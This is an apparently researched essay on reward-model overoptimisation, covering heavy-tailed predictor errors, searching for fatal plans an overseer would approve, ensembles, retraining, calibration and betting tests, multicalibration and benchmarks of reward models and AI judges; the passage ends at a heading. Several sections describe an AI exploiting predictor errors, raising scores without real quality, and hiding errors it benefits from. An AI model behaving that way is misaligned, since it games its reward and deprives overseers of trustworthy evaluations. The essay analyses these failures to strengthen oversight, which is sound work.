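If the predictor's errors are heavy-tailed, the AI can raise its average score without limit, for almost no penalty, by very rarely giving an answer with an extremely high score. Nearly all its answers are as good or bad as before, so true quality doesn't improve. If the errors are normally distributed, the penalty for doing this is too large. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty can make true quality arbitrarily high.

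Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one reward model would overrate. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points, at a divergence of about 13. So heavy tails probably weren't causing much trouble in these models. Kwa and colleagues still doubt that the errors are independent of quality in practice, and they think future reward models could have heavier tails.

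Limiting the range of scores prevents this failure. A predictor that outputs the probability of approval already has such a limit, since a probability can't exceed 1. But the limit doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimisation, which happened in the example with the trick even though all the scores were between 0 and 1.

### A fatal plan that she would approve

Yudkowsky warns that a user might approve a fatal plan by mistake. This risk is more serious when an AI searches for plans she would approve. The predictor makes no error when it rates a fatal plan highly in this case, because she would approve it.

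Suppose one plan in a million is disastrous in a way that a human judge would miss, and looks better to her than any sound plan. If she reads 50 ordinary plans a month, she will come across one of these about every 1,700 years. An AI that searches ten million plans will find about ten of them and select one almost every time. Improving the predictor makes this failure more likely, because a better predictor would correctly give such a plan the high rating that a crude predictor might miss.

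The overseer's own errors also produce an optimiser's curse. In the example with 100 drafts, suppose the predictor forecasts her verdicts perfectly, and each verdict equals the draft's worth plus an error with standard deviation 1. The top draft gets a verdict of about 3.5 but is worth about 1.8. Shrinking the score correctly would require information about how often and how badly she is wrong, which her verdicts alone don't provide. Even if the AI knows nothing that she doesn't, the search will favour the plans she overrates as long as her errors vary.

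Christiano held that a safe design should never optimise plans to get past the overseer's judgement, and granted that something might go wrong if it did. His pseudo-genie predicts which instructions the overseer would give and follows them, without searching for instructions she would rate highly. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore much weaker against the pseudo-genie than against an approval-directed agent, which chooses the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano acknowledged that acting on the overseer's approval rather than imitating her instructions might raise further concerns.

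A system that avoids the search and only follows predicted instructions can't use a plan she would never have thought of. If other AI systems help her devise better plans, the problem may return in their searches. Yudkowsky expected the argument to continue, with Christiano adding a mechanism to block each bad plan and Yudkowsky finding another. He also expected that they would still disagree about a finished design, and that mathematics alone wouldn't settle the disagreement. His logic is sound, but nobody knows how common these bad plans are or how hard an AI would have to search to find one.

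### Labelling what the AI does now

Developers can reduce overoptimisation by collecting new human labels on the AI's current outputs and retraining the predictor on them. If the AI has learned to polish drafts without checking the figures, the overseer will reject many of those drafts, and the predictor will learn that polish is now only weak evidence of approval. Counterfactual oversight provides these labels automatically.

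Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by

$$\beta\,d\log k.$$

Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. They expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. The formula also implies that retraining does not reduce the optimiser's curse, which is part of $\alpha$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise describes an analysis in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each time.

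New labels can only correct errors that appear in the sample. If 10% of the AI's current drafts exploit some error, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 0.5% of the time. If one draft in 1,000 does, the sample will miss it 95% of the time. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proposes choosing which outputs to label by a worst-case analysis of what the true reward could be, whereas most earlier methods choose outputs the model is uncertain about. Choosing well should make a limited number of labels more useful, but it can't expose a plan that the overseer approves by mistake.

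### Several predictors, and deliberate pessimism

Another remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained predictors. Averaging four predictors with independent errors would cut the error variance in the 100-draft example from 1 to 0.25 and raise the winner's true rating from about 1.8 to 2.2. But predictors trained on the same verdicts are likely to share many errors. If errors shared by all four made up half of each predictor's error variance, the winner's true rating would reach only about 2.0. In 2023 work cited by Aouad and colleagues, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

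An ensemble also gives a rough measure of uncertainty, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes as a practical way to counter overoptimisation. If three predictors give a draft 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, the foundation might use the lowest score instead of the average, 0.65. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gets a similar effect from a single reward model by penalising answers whose internal features are unusual compared with those of the AI's answers before reinforcement learning.

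A pessimistic predictor isn't epistemically efficient, because anyone who knows how it works can foresee that its estimates will tend to be too low. This can be worth accepting, since an AI that searches for high scores has less to gain from drafts on which the predictors' estimates differ. But it also puts good but unusual drafts at a disadvantage. And if all the predictors correctly forecast that the overseer will approve a disastrous plan, their estimates will agree, so pessimism of this kind won't stop the plan.

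### Searching less

Limiting the search can help even when the overseer would approve a bad plan by mistake. In best-of-n sampling, the AI can only choose among $n$ plans proposed by the original model. If that model proposes a certain kind of disastrous plan with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of choosing one is at most $n\varepsilon$, however highly the predictor and the overseer rate such plans. For example, if one in a million proposals is disastrous in this way and the AI chooses among six, the chance is at most six in a million.

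A limit on KL divergence provides much weaker protection. Choosing the best of six candidates produces a divergence of about 0.96. An AI trained by reinforcement learning could stay within the same divergence and still choose the disastrous kind of plan about 9% of the time, if all of the change went into making that kind of plan more likely. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially at little divergence, so the same KL limit can allow very different changes in behaviour depending on the method.

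Searching less also finds fewer good plans. In the example with normal errors, the best of six drafts has a true rating of about 0.9, half of what the foundation gets by comparing 100. The foundation could look for the best $n$ by collecting real verdicts on the winners at several values of $n$, but this would detect only a fall in her ratings. The limit of $n\varepsilon$ also depends on how rarely the original model proposes disastrous plans, which may no longer be rare if developers have already trained that model on predicted approval.

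## How can one test whether a predictor is efficient?

Nobody can check every correction that an observer might make to a set of predictions, but the foundation's director can recruit some observers, show them drafts with the predicted probabilities, and see whether they can improve on the predictions. For this she needs verdicts that the overseer reached without seeing the predictions. The drafts must also be absent from the model's training data, because a model can fit that data closely and still make foreseeable errors on new drafts.

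### Predicting a long deliberation

The foundation could easily set up Christiano's test, in which an AI and a person try to predict the outcome of an extended deliberation. The director picks 50 drafts at random and records what a reader would have known about each. A colleague of the overseer spends five minutes on each draft and estimates the chance that the overseer will approve it, and the model does the same. The overseer then takes as long as she needs to reach a considered judgement, and the director compares the squared errors of the two sets of estimates. On Arbital, Christiano suggested that AI systems might already be able to pass this test in simple contexts.

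If the model wins, the foundation should prefer it to the colleague when it can use only one of them. But winning doesn't show that the model is efficient relative to the colleague. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine et al., 2023) gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of two independent quantities and some noise. An algorithm has a precise measurement of one quantity and no information about the other. An expert sees both, but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and does so inconsistently. The algorithm can be much more accurate than the expert, even though the expert's information about the second quantity would improve the algorithm's predictions.

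They propose a test that detects this kind of knowledge. To apply it at the foundation, the director would first pair up drafts with nearly the same predicted probability. She would then flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the colleague's two estimates. After going through all the pairs, she would recalculate the colleague's total error, and she would repeat the flips and the calculation a thousand times. If the colleague's estimates contain nothing useful beyond the prediction, the original error should be typical of the errors after swapping. If it is lower than 99% of them, the colleague probably knows something the model's prediction doesn't reflect.

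Alur and colleagues used the test on emergency-room doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score, calculated from nine inputs, was arguably more accurate overall than the doctors at identifying which patients needed to be in hospital. The test still found strong evidence that the doctors were using information the score lacked. In Yudkowsky's terms, the score was inefficient relative to the doctors.

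### A contest to predict the errors

The definition of efficiency suggests a more direct test, a *residual contest*. Each challenger sees a draft and its predicted probability, and answers "too low" (+1), "too high" (−1) or "no opinion" (0). After the overseer gives her verdict, the director multiplies the answer by the residual to get a score. A challenger whose average score is clearly above zero can predict the model's errors. The prover in prover-estimator debate earns the same kind of reward.

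Suppose the contest uses 400 drafts. One challenger answers "too high" for 100 of them, all with a predicted probability of 0.60, and has no opinion about the rest. The model expects 60 approvals among the 100, but the overseer gives only 45. The challenger's total score is 15, or 0.0375 per draft over the whole contest. If the predictions were right, the total would have a standard deviation of

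$$\sqrt{100\times0.6\times0.4}\approx4.9,$$

so a score this high would occur by luck about once in 1,000 contests. Even if 20 challengers took part, the chance that any of them would do so well by luck would be only about 2%. Lowering the prediction for such drafts to 0.45 would reduce their average squared error by $0.15^2$, or 0.0225.

If the model overestimates every draft's chance of approval, a challenger can score well by always answering "too high" without reading anything. The director can avoid rewarding this by scoring challengers on the covariance between their answers and the residuals, which is zero for a challenger who always gives the same answer. She then has to check for general bias separately by comparing the total number of approvals with the total the model predicted.

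Small biases are hard to detect this way. If the true approval rate for the challenger's drafts were 0.55 instead of 0.45, the overseer would have to judge about 384 of them before the expected score reached two standard deviations. If a quarter of the 50 drafts she judges each month are of this kind, that would take more than two and a half years.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use covariance to find out where human judgement helps. They divide the cases into subsets within which no model of a chosen type can predict the outcome much better than by guessing the subset's average. If an expert's opinion still correlates with the outcome inside a subset, it must contain something those models miss. A simple formula based on the expert's opinion then beats every such model there, reducing the squared error by at least

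$$4\,\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)^2,$$

apart from a small tolerance, where $\hat Y$ is the expert's prediction. Suppose the overseer approves half the drafts in a subset and a reviewer recommends half of them. If she approves 70% of the recommended drafts and 30% of the others, the covariance is 0.10 and the squared error falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

In one experiment on diagnosing a collapsed lung from chest X-rays, the algorithms did at least as well as the doctors on average. But the doctors' judgement improved the predictions for an identifiable group of nearly 30% of the patients. Human judgement also added a lot where several models agreed, so agreement among models isn't good evidence of efficiency.

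A challenger can be useful even if they are usually wrong. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) compared panels of AI judges on four sets of labelled comparisons and found that using every judge and calibrating the combined result worked better than keeping only the most accurate judges. Li also shows that even a judge that does worse than chance can help, if its biases are learnable and it adds information the other judges don't. The director should therefore look for any reliable relationship between a challenger's answers and the residuals, including a negative one.

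### Betting on each verdict

In an ordinary statistical test, the director has to decide beforehand how many verdicts to collect. If she checks the scores every month and stops as soon as one is impressive, she will too often mistake luck for evidence. A betting test lets her check the scores whenever she likes without this problem.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use such tests to check whether a deployed model treats two groups equally. Their method needs only a small change to test for predictable residuals. A challenger starts with \$1 of play money. Before each verdict, the challenger chooses a stake $\lambda$ between −1 and 1, and the verdict then multiplies the money by

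$$1+\lambda\,(Y-p).$$

If the prediction $p$ is right, this factor averages 1 whatever the stake, so the challenger cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the challenger's money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ dollars is then at most $\alpha$. For example, a challenger has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching \$20 against a predictor that is efficient relative to them.

Suppose the model gives some drafts a 0.60 probability of approval and the challenger thinks the probability is 0.45. A stake of −0.625 multiplies the challenger's money by 0.75 for each approval and by 1.375 for each rejection. If the overseer approves 45 of 100 such drafts, the challenger's initial \$1 becomes $0.75^{45}\times1.375^{55}$, or about \$96. If the overseer approves 60, as the model predicted, it shrinks to about one cent.

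*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) argues that results like these are easier to understand than conventional significance levels, since everyone knows that a gambler can be lucky. It suggests that multiplying the money by 5 might deserve attention, and multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. The bets don't have to follow a plan. Someone who doubts a weather forecaster can bet on rain one day and temperature the next, and turning \$1 into \$1,000 over a year or two would be convincing evidence against the forecaster. If 20 challengers start with \$1 each, the director should count all their money together, because they have only broken even if one of them reaches \$20 and the others lose everything.

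Forecasters already use these methods. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) applies them to weather forecasts, and *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) applies them to inflation forecasts. The inflation study treats its test as valid at any stopping time only for forecasts one period ahead, because forecasts of more distant outcomes overlap. The foundation would have a similar problem if the overseer took weeks to reach each verdict and challengers had to bet on several drafts before learning any results.

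### Multicalibration

People test only the corrections they think of, but a program can test a long list of them. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) developed a method for this in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* because they were concerned about discrimination. A lender's model might give everyone in a poor neighbourhood the same low chance of repaying a loan. That estimate can be perfectly calibrated for the neighbourhood as a whole and still be unfair to residents who would repay.

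They begin with a collection $\mathcal C$ of groups, which can overlap. A predictor is *multicalibrated* if it is approximately calibrated within every group at once:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid x\in S,\;p(x)=v\big]-v\,\big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every group } S\in\mathcal C\text{ and every prediction } v.$$

Multicalibration allows exceptions covering at most a share $\alpha$ of each group. If the foundation's groups include first-time applicants, the overseer should approve about 70% of their drafts that receive a prediction of 0.70. Multiaccuracy is weaker because it requires only that the average prediction for each group be right.

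Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also provide an algorithm that makes a predictor multicalibrated by repeatedly patching it:

1. Start by giving every draft a probability of 0.5, or use an existing model's predictions.
2. Sort the drafts into bins by prediction, such as 0.6 to 0.7.
3. For each group and bin, compare the average prediction with the average verdict, ignoring combinations that contain very few drafts.
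4. If the two averages differ by too much, shift all the predictions for that group and bin by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when a complete pass finds nothing to correct. Then replace each prediction with the average for its bin.

The program has to make repeated passes because a correction for first-time applicants also changes the predictions for health proposals if some drafts belong to both groups. It eventually finishes because each patch brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. If a patch shifts the predictions for a share $w$ of the drafts by $\delta$, the average squared distance from the true probabilities falls by at least $w\delta^2$ (assuming the averages are exact). Suppose each group contains at least 10% of the drafts, the bins have a width of 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The smallest combinations that the program checks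 then contain 0.1% of the drafts, so each patch reduces the average squared distance by at least 0.00001. This distance is at most 0.25 at the start, so the program makes at most 25,000 patches, no matter how many groups are on the list.

The shortage of verdicts is a bigger obstacle. In the same example with 1,000 groups, the proven bound is roughly 7,000 verdicts for multiaccuracy and roughly 70 million for multicalibration, ignoring constants and minor factors. One reason multicalibration needs more is that each patch changes the bins, so the program uses verdicts it has already seen to choose its later questions, and may start fitting their noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by having the program submit a guess for each average and revealing the answer only if the guess is far off. These bounds are for the worst case, and far fewer verdicts may be enough in practice, but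 a foundation that collects 600 a year can only check a short list of large groups.

The director can at least put known biases on the list, such as the preference for longer answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gets more accurate rankings from AI judges by including answer length in the calibration. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) calibrates an AI judge separately for different groups, and warns that this may not work for groups missing from the calibration data.

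### Why violations can be hard to find

Step 3 is slow when the list is long. If the foundation records 1,000 yes-or-no facts about each draft and wants to check every group that four of them can define, it has more than 600 billion groups to check. A faster program would have to find a badly predicted group without trying them all.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this is essentially as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, in which a program receives labelled examples and a class of possible rules. If some rule in the class matches the labels noticeably better than chance, the program has to return a rule that does at least slightly better than chance. The learning is called "agnostic" because no rule needs to fit the labels perfectly.

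The foundation can look for a badly predicted group by using the residuals as labels. If the model overrates some group, membership of that group correlates with negative residuals, so a weak agnostic learner will find a rule that helps predict them. The rule may not match any group on the list, but the foundation can still use it to improve the predictions. The reduction also works in reverse. With a fast way to produce multicalibrated predictors, one could solve any weak agnostic learning problem by training such a predictor on its labels and using the sign of each prediction as the rule. Computer scientists consider agnostic learning very hard in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the time needed for multicalibration must, in the worst case, grow as some power of the number of groups.

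So a program may find no violations even though the model has large, systematic errors. If nobody else can find these errors either, they may do little harm. But an AI that wrote the drafts might not need to search for them, because it could have created the pattern itself.

### Real verdicts and simulated ones

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies a condition much like the one on Bob's probabilities in prover-estimator debate. A predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* for auditors of a given kind if none of them can tell the overseer's real verdicts from ones simulated from the predicted probabilities.

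The test becomes more demanding as the auditor gets more access. An auditor who sees only drafts and verdicts can test for something equivalent to multiaccuracy, while one who also sees the prediction for each draft can test for multicalibration. An auditor with more access could request predictions on drafts they choose, or read the predictor's code. Dwork and colleagues show that predictors can in principle satisfy even these auditors, but under plausible assumptions, such a predictor may have to be vastly more complex than the auditors' tests. They conclude that auditors of risk-prediction software, such as the programs some American courts use, should be able to query it rather than just study its past predictions.

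This matters for oversight because an AI in training has that kind of access, since it can write any draft and receive a predicted rating. A predictor that passes every test on a fixed set of drafts may still have errors that the AI can find by experimenting, so the foundation's challengers should be able to experiment too.

### What random consultation guarantees

A test on one set of drafts is informative about other drafts only if they are similar. Developers usually label some data, train a model and then deploy it, by which time the data may be out of date or contain patterns that don't hold in use. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano recommends labelling a random sample of the deployed system's decisions, chosen only after the system has made them. If the system cannot predict which cases people will label, it cannot treat those cases differently, and labelled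 cases cannot differ systematically from unlabelled ones. For example, if applicants start using AI to polish their drafts, polished drafts will tend to make up the same share of the sample as of the foundation's inbox.

Christiano thinks this is more caution than most systems need, and would be surprised if researchers ever had to use a cryptographic random number generator to select cases. He values it mainly as evidence that misleading training data needn't be an insurmountable problem for very powerful systems.

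*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* adds that the guarantee holds only if the labels don't depend on the system's output, since otherwise a prediction could be self-fulfilling. A commenter points out that this condition can fail when several organisations run such systems, because each may hide its own predictions from its labellers while they still see everyone else's. Even when all the guarantee's conditions hold, a system may perform badly after a sudden change until new labels correct it.

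A random sample can still miss rare errors. Suppose a system makes ten million decisions a day and sends 100 of them to the overseer, which is Christiano's rate of 0.001%. If the true rate of serious errors is $e$, the chance that none of the 100 shows one is $(1-e)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when $e$ is about 3%. So if none does, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still about 3%, or 300,000 decisions a day.

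| Labels, with no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Possible errors among ten million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

Labels accumulate slowly. After a year there would be 36,500 labels, and even if none of them had revealed an error, the bound would still be about 800 errors a day, assuming that the error rate hadn't changed during the year.

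Christiano's advice to consult the overseer when the stakes are high would help. If 1,000 of the ten million decisions are important, she could review a random 100 of those each day. If she found no errors, there would probably be no more than about 30 among the 1,000. Chugg and colleagues' betting tests allow some groups to be sampled more heavily than others, and the sampling rates to change over time. But someone has to recognise beforehand which decisions are important.

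### An overseer who disagrees with herself

The overseer won't always give the same verdict on the same draft, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. Suppose she judges some drafts twice, far enough apart that she has forgotten her first verdict, and agrees with herself 80% of the time. If every verdict is equally firm, she gives her more usual answer with some probability $q$, and two verdicts agree when both are usual or both are unusual:

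$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.8,\quad\text{so}\quad q=\frac{1+\sqrt{0.6}}{2}\approx0.89.$$

Even a predictor that always knew her usual answer would be right only about 89% of the time, a limit called the *noise ceiling*. The ceiling is lower if her verdicts are firmer on some drafts than on others. For example, she might be completely consistent on 60% of drafts and effectively toss a coin on the other 40%. She would still agree with herself 80% of the time, but no predictor could exceed 80% accuracy.

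Squared error avoids this ambiguity. A draft that she approves with probability $q$ contributes $2q(1-q)$ to her rate of disagreement with herself and at least $q(1-q)$ to the squared error of any predictor. The lowest possible squared error is therefore 0.10, half her disagreement rate, however firmness varies. The director can use this to put an upper bound on the model's inefficiency without finding the right challenger. If the model's squared error is 0.13, nobody can reduce it by more than 0.03 unless they know something about why her verdicts vary. The minimum of 0.10 is a rough estimate, though, with a standard error of 0.02 if it comes from 100 repeated drafts.

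Some of the apparent noise may be predictable. A study by Eren and Mocan, cited in Alur and colleagues' *Auditing for Human Expertise*, found that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. A predictor with access to the football results could beat a noise ceiling calculated without them. A developer who wants the overseer's considered judgement should instead average over such influences by having her judge the same draft on several occasions.

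### When no challenger wins

If every challenger fails, this shows only that the model is efficient relative to those challengers, on the kinds of drafts they saw, and within the precision that the number of verdicts allows. An AI might be a stronger challenger than any of them, but its failure would be informative only if it was trying to win, and an AI that benefits from the predictor's errors has a reason not to reveal them. The foundation would also have to repeat the contest after each round of training on predicted approval, using drafts from the newly trained AI.

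## How closely do reward models and AI judges predict human ratings?

Only the foundation can test how well its predictor forecasts its own overseer, but researchers have published many tests on more ordinary ratings, usually the choices that chat users or paid raters make between two answers. Some of these tests cover reward models, and others cover *AI judges*, which are general language models that developers ask to compare or grade answers. Most report accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the predictor and the person pick the same answer. Accuracy can't establish that a predictor is efficient, but it indicates how often the predictor is wrong, and a few studies also show in which direction it errs.

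### Benchmarks that measure correctness

Some of the best-known benchmarks for reward models contain few human preferences. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 prompts for *RewardBench 2*. In most categories, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Programs checked whether answers obeyed precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. The team checked every maths item by hand. They preferred tests of accuracy because human preferences are subjective.

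The best model tested scored 84.1% overall, with 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3% on precise instructions. These scores are weak evidence of how well a model predicts human ratings. If raters tend to miss a certain kind of factual error, a reward model that correctly predicts their choices will lose points for doing so.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) explains that JudgeBench, another popular benchmark, also records correctness. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) compares long research reports, using labels that began as scores from two AI judges and were then verified by people. High accuracy on this benchmark therefore partly reflects agreement between AIs.

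### Sixteen thousand votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common test of how well models predict human preferences. The test uses 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Excluding ties, the best predictor was a group of AI judges, which agreed with 68.6% of the votes. The best reward model agreed with 66.6%. The benchmark separately tests whether models prefer verifiably correct answers.

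In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the AI company Skywork reported a large improvement with small reward models trained on 26 million comparisons (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). People carefully labelled a small part of the data, often using search engines and other tools, and AI systems used those labels as examples when judging more. The comparison below includes two *reasoning* or *generative* reward models, which write out an assessment before giving a verdict.

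| Predictor | Agreement with human votes | Accuracy on verifiable correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as an AI judge | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as an AI judge | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, generative | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| J1-Llama-70B, reasoning | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 77.3% | 83.4% |
| The same, with 14 million discarded comparisons relabelled and added | 79.8% | 87.2% |

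If the last two rows are right, the earlier models were far from efficient, because a better-trained model could correct many of their errors using the same prompts and answers. But the developer reported these figures itself. The votes have also been public since 2024, and Frick and colleagues call leakage of their benchmark into training data "a very real possibility". Chatbot Arena can collect new votes at any time, and these would provide a cleaner test.

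In a smaller test, *DualEval* (2026) also found large differences between a public reward model and a proprietary one. Across 891 pairs with a clear human winner, the proprietary model picked the winner in 87.5% of maths pairs, 73.9% of coding pairs and 74.2% of general pairs, compared with 70.8%, 57.3% and 59.6% for the public model.

Reasoning seems to help more with correctness than with preferences. J1-Llama-70B did better than GPT-4o on correctness but slightly worse on human votes. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason in different ways before choosing an answer. Considering many criteria raised its accuracy on preference tasks by 1.1 percentage points and lowered it on correctness tasks by 2.0. Working through the problem in depth lowered accuracy on preferences by 2.3 points and raised it on correctness by 0.6.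 Reinforcement learning then improved their ordinary reasoning model by 4.2 points on correctness but only 0.7 on preferences. The preference results are rough evidence about human preferences, since the tasks include items from RewardBench 2, whose labels record accuracy.

Frick and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's accuracy on human votes matters in training. They trained nine versions of the same language model, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 new votes to rank them. Accuracy on human votes predicted this ranking better than any of their other measures. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted it better than its average scores did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any weak area during training, which is the same concern as overoptimisation.

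### How often do people agree with each other?

An accuracy of 68% might be close to the best possible if people often disagree. Chatbot Arena's votes can't show how often they do, because each comparison in the benchmark has only one vote.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time. They agreed most on law and science and least on the arts and daily life. A model trained on their choices reached 65.7% accuracy on new pairs. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on accuracy and attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs.

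That conclusion overrates the model. As with the noise ceiling for a single overseer, the limit depends on how the disagreement is distributed. Here it could be anywhere from 71.4% to about 83%, so the model may have been anywhere from 6 to 17 points below it.

People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had originally called one answer "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the results suggest that close comparisons are hard to predict partly because people's verdicts on them are unstable.

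Disagreement can also come from raters missing something. The three PhD-level annotators for DeepResearch RewardBench agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. Some of that gain may come from persuasion or deference rather than better judgement.

How closely AI judges match human ratings depends heavily on the kind of question. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked whether chatbot responses violated specific rules, and an AI judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (88.9%). *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had five AI judges and three people score the same answers to questions about culture. For the quality of the answers, the correlation between AI and human scores was 88% as high as the correlation between two people's scores. For two more subjective scales, it was 58% and 66% as high.

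Other studies find equally uneven results. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI judge's scores correlated at 0.575 with the average of three human raters for image generation, but only 0.171 for outreach messages and 0.156 for invented acronyms. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.60 between human and AI ratings of how guarded a response was, but only 0.14 for how deferential it was. Averaging the ratings for each model improved agreement substantially. An AI judge may therefore be good enough to rank 25 models but a poor guide to any single response, and the foundation has to decide about single drafts.

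Averages can also flatter a judge. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that an AI judge's scores correlated more strongly with the mean of 16 experts than individual experts' scores correlated with each other. This is partly a result of the averaging. If any two experts' scores have a correlation of $r$, then one more expert of the same kind would have a correlation with the mean of $n$ others of

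$$\frac{r\sqrt n}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)r}}.$$

If the ratings of any two experts correlate at $r=0.3$, one expert's ratings should correlate at about 0.51 with the mean of $n=16$ others. A judge no better than an ordinary expert would therefore seem to beat the experts easily if its correlation with the mean were compared with the correlation between two experts. A fair test would compare the judge with individual experts, or compare each expert with the mean of the others.

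### Vague answers, jargon and flattery

An accurate predictor reproduces the overseer's biases. If she prefers long drafts, the model is inefficient about her judgement only if it gives length more or less weight than she does.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared four reward models and three AI judges with human raters on five features of writing, such as length. They used a language model to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. They report how often the models preferred the altered answer and how often the models disagreed with the human majority. They call the second figure "miscalibration", though it measures disagreement on individual pairs rather than calibration.

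The results for reward models varied by feature:

- **Lists.** The models preferred answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked them about as much. The models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of these pairs.
- **Jargon and vagueness.** The models preferred these answers much more often than people did, and disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs.
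- **Agreement with the user.** The models preferred flattering answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with the majority on roughly 40% of individual pairs.
- **Length.** The models preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, again with substantial disagreement on individual pairs.

The models prefer lists mostly because people do. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer had a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. Correcting the models' preference would make them worse at predicting people's choices, even if lists are overused.

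Jargon and vagueness are different. If a model disagrees with the majority on more than half of the pairs, always predicting the opposite of its choice would be right more often. Anyone who can recognise a vague answer could therefore predict the direction of the error. In Yudkowsky's terms, which Bharadwaj and colleagues don't use, the reward models were inefficient relative to an ordinary careful reader, at least on these artificial pairs. Such pairs may be rare among ordinary answers, but they would become common if an AI learned that vague writing scores well.

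The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did overall, but often in different cases. Knowing only that an answer flatters the user therefore wouldn't help anyone correct the models' predictions. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because the majority vote of three people is unreliable when two answers are close. Someone who knows when people find flattery annoying might be able to predict the rest.

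The AI judges showed a clearer bias toward flattery. They preferred flattering answers around 75–85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time. Overall, the judges differed most from people's choices on length and vagueness. A foundation that replaced its reward model with an AI judge would still get predictable errors, but different ones.

### Position and the judge's own style

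AI judges that compare two answers can be influenced by which comes first. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) avoids this by having the judge score each answer separately. Frick et al. and Liu et al. randomize the order, so neither answer benefits on average, but each prediction still contains an error that someone who knows the order could foresee. Running the judge in both orders and averaging the two predictions removes this error. For example, if a judge gives draft A a 70% chance of winning when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 60%.

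People may favour the first answer too. If the overseer always reads drafts in list order and tends to prefer the earlier ones, an accurate predictor of her quick verdicts should account for that order. The AI judge errs when it responds to an order she never saw, or responds more strongly than she does to the same order.

AI judges also tend to favour their own text. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, later work linked this to how familiar the text is to the judge, and not only to whether a model from the same family wrote it. Human raters have no obvious reason to share this preference, so it probably makes the judge's scores differ from theirs, though they might like the same style for other reasons. To find out, developers would have to compare the judge's scores with human scores, both on the judge's own text and on other models' text. If the judge overrates only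 its own text, anyone who knows which model wrote each text can correct the scores.

This bias can also affect benchmarks. HelpSteer3-Preference points out that GPT-4 supplied the labels for some prompts in the original RewardBench. This favored reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, so a high score did not necessarily mean that a model agreed with people.

### Correcting for length

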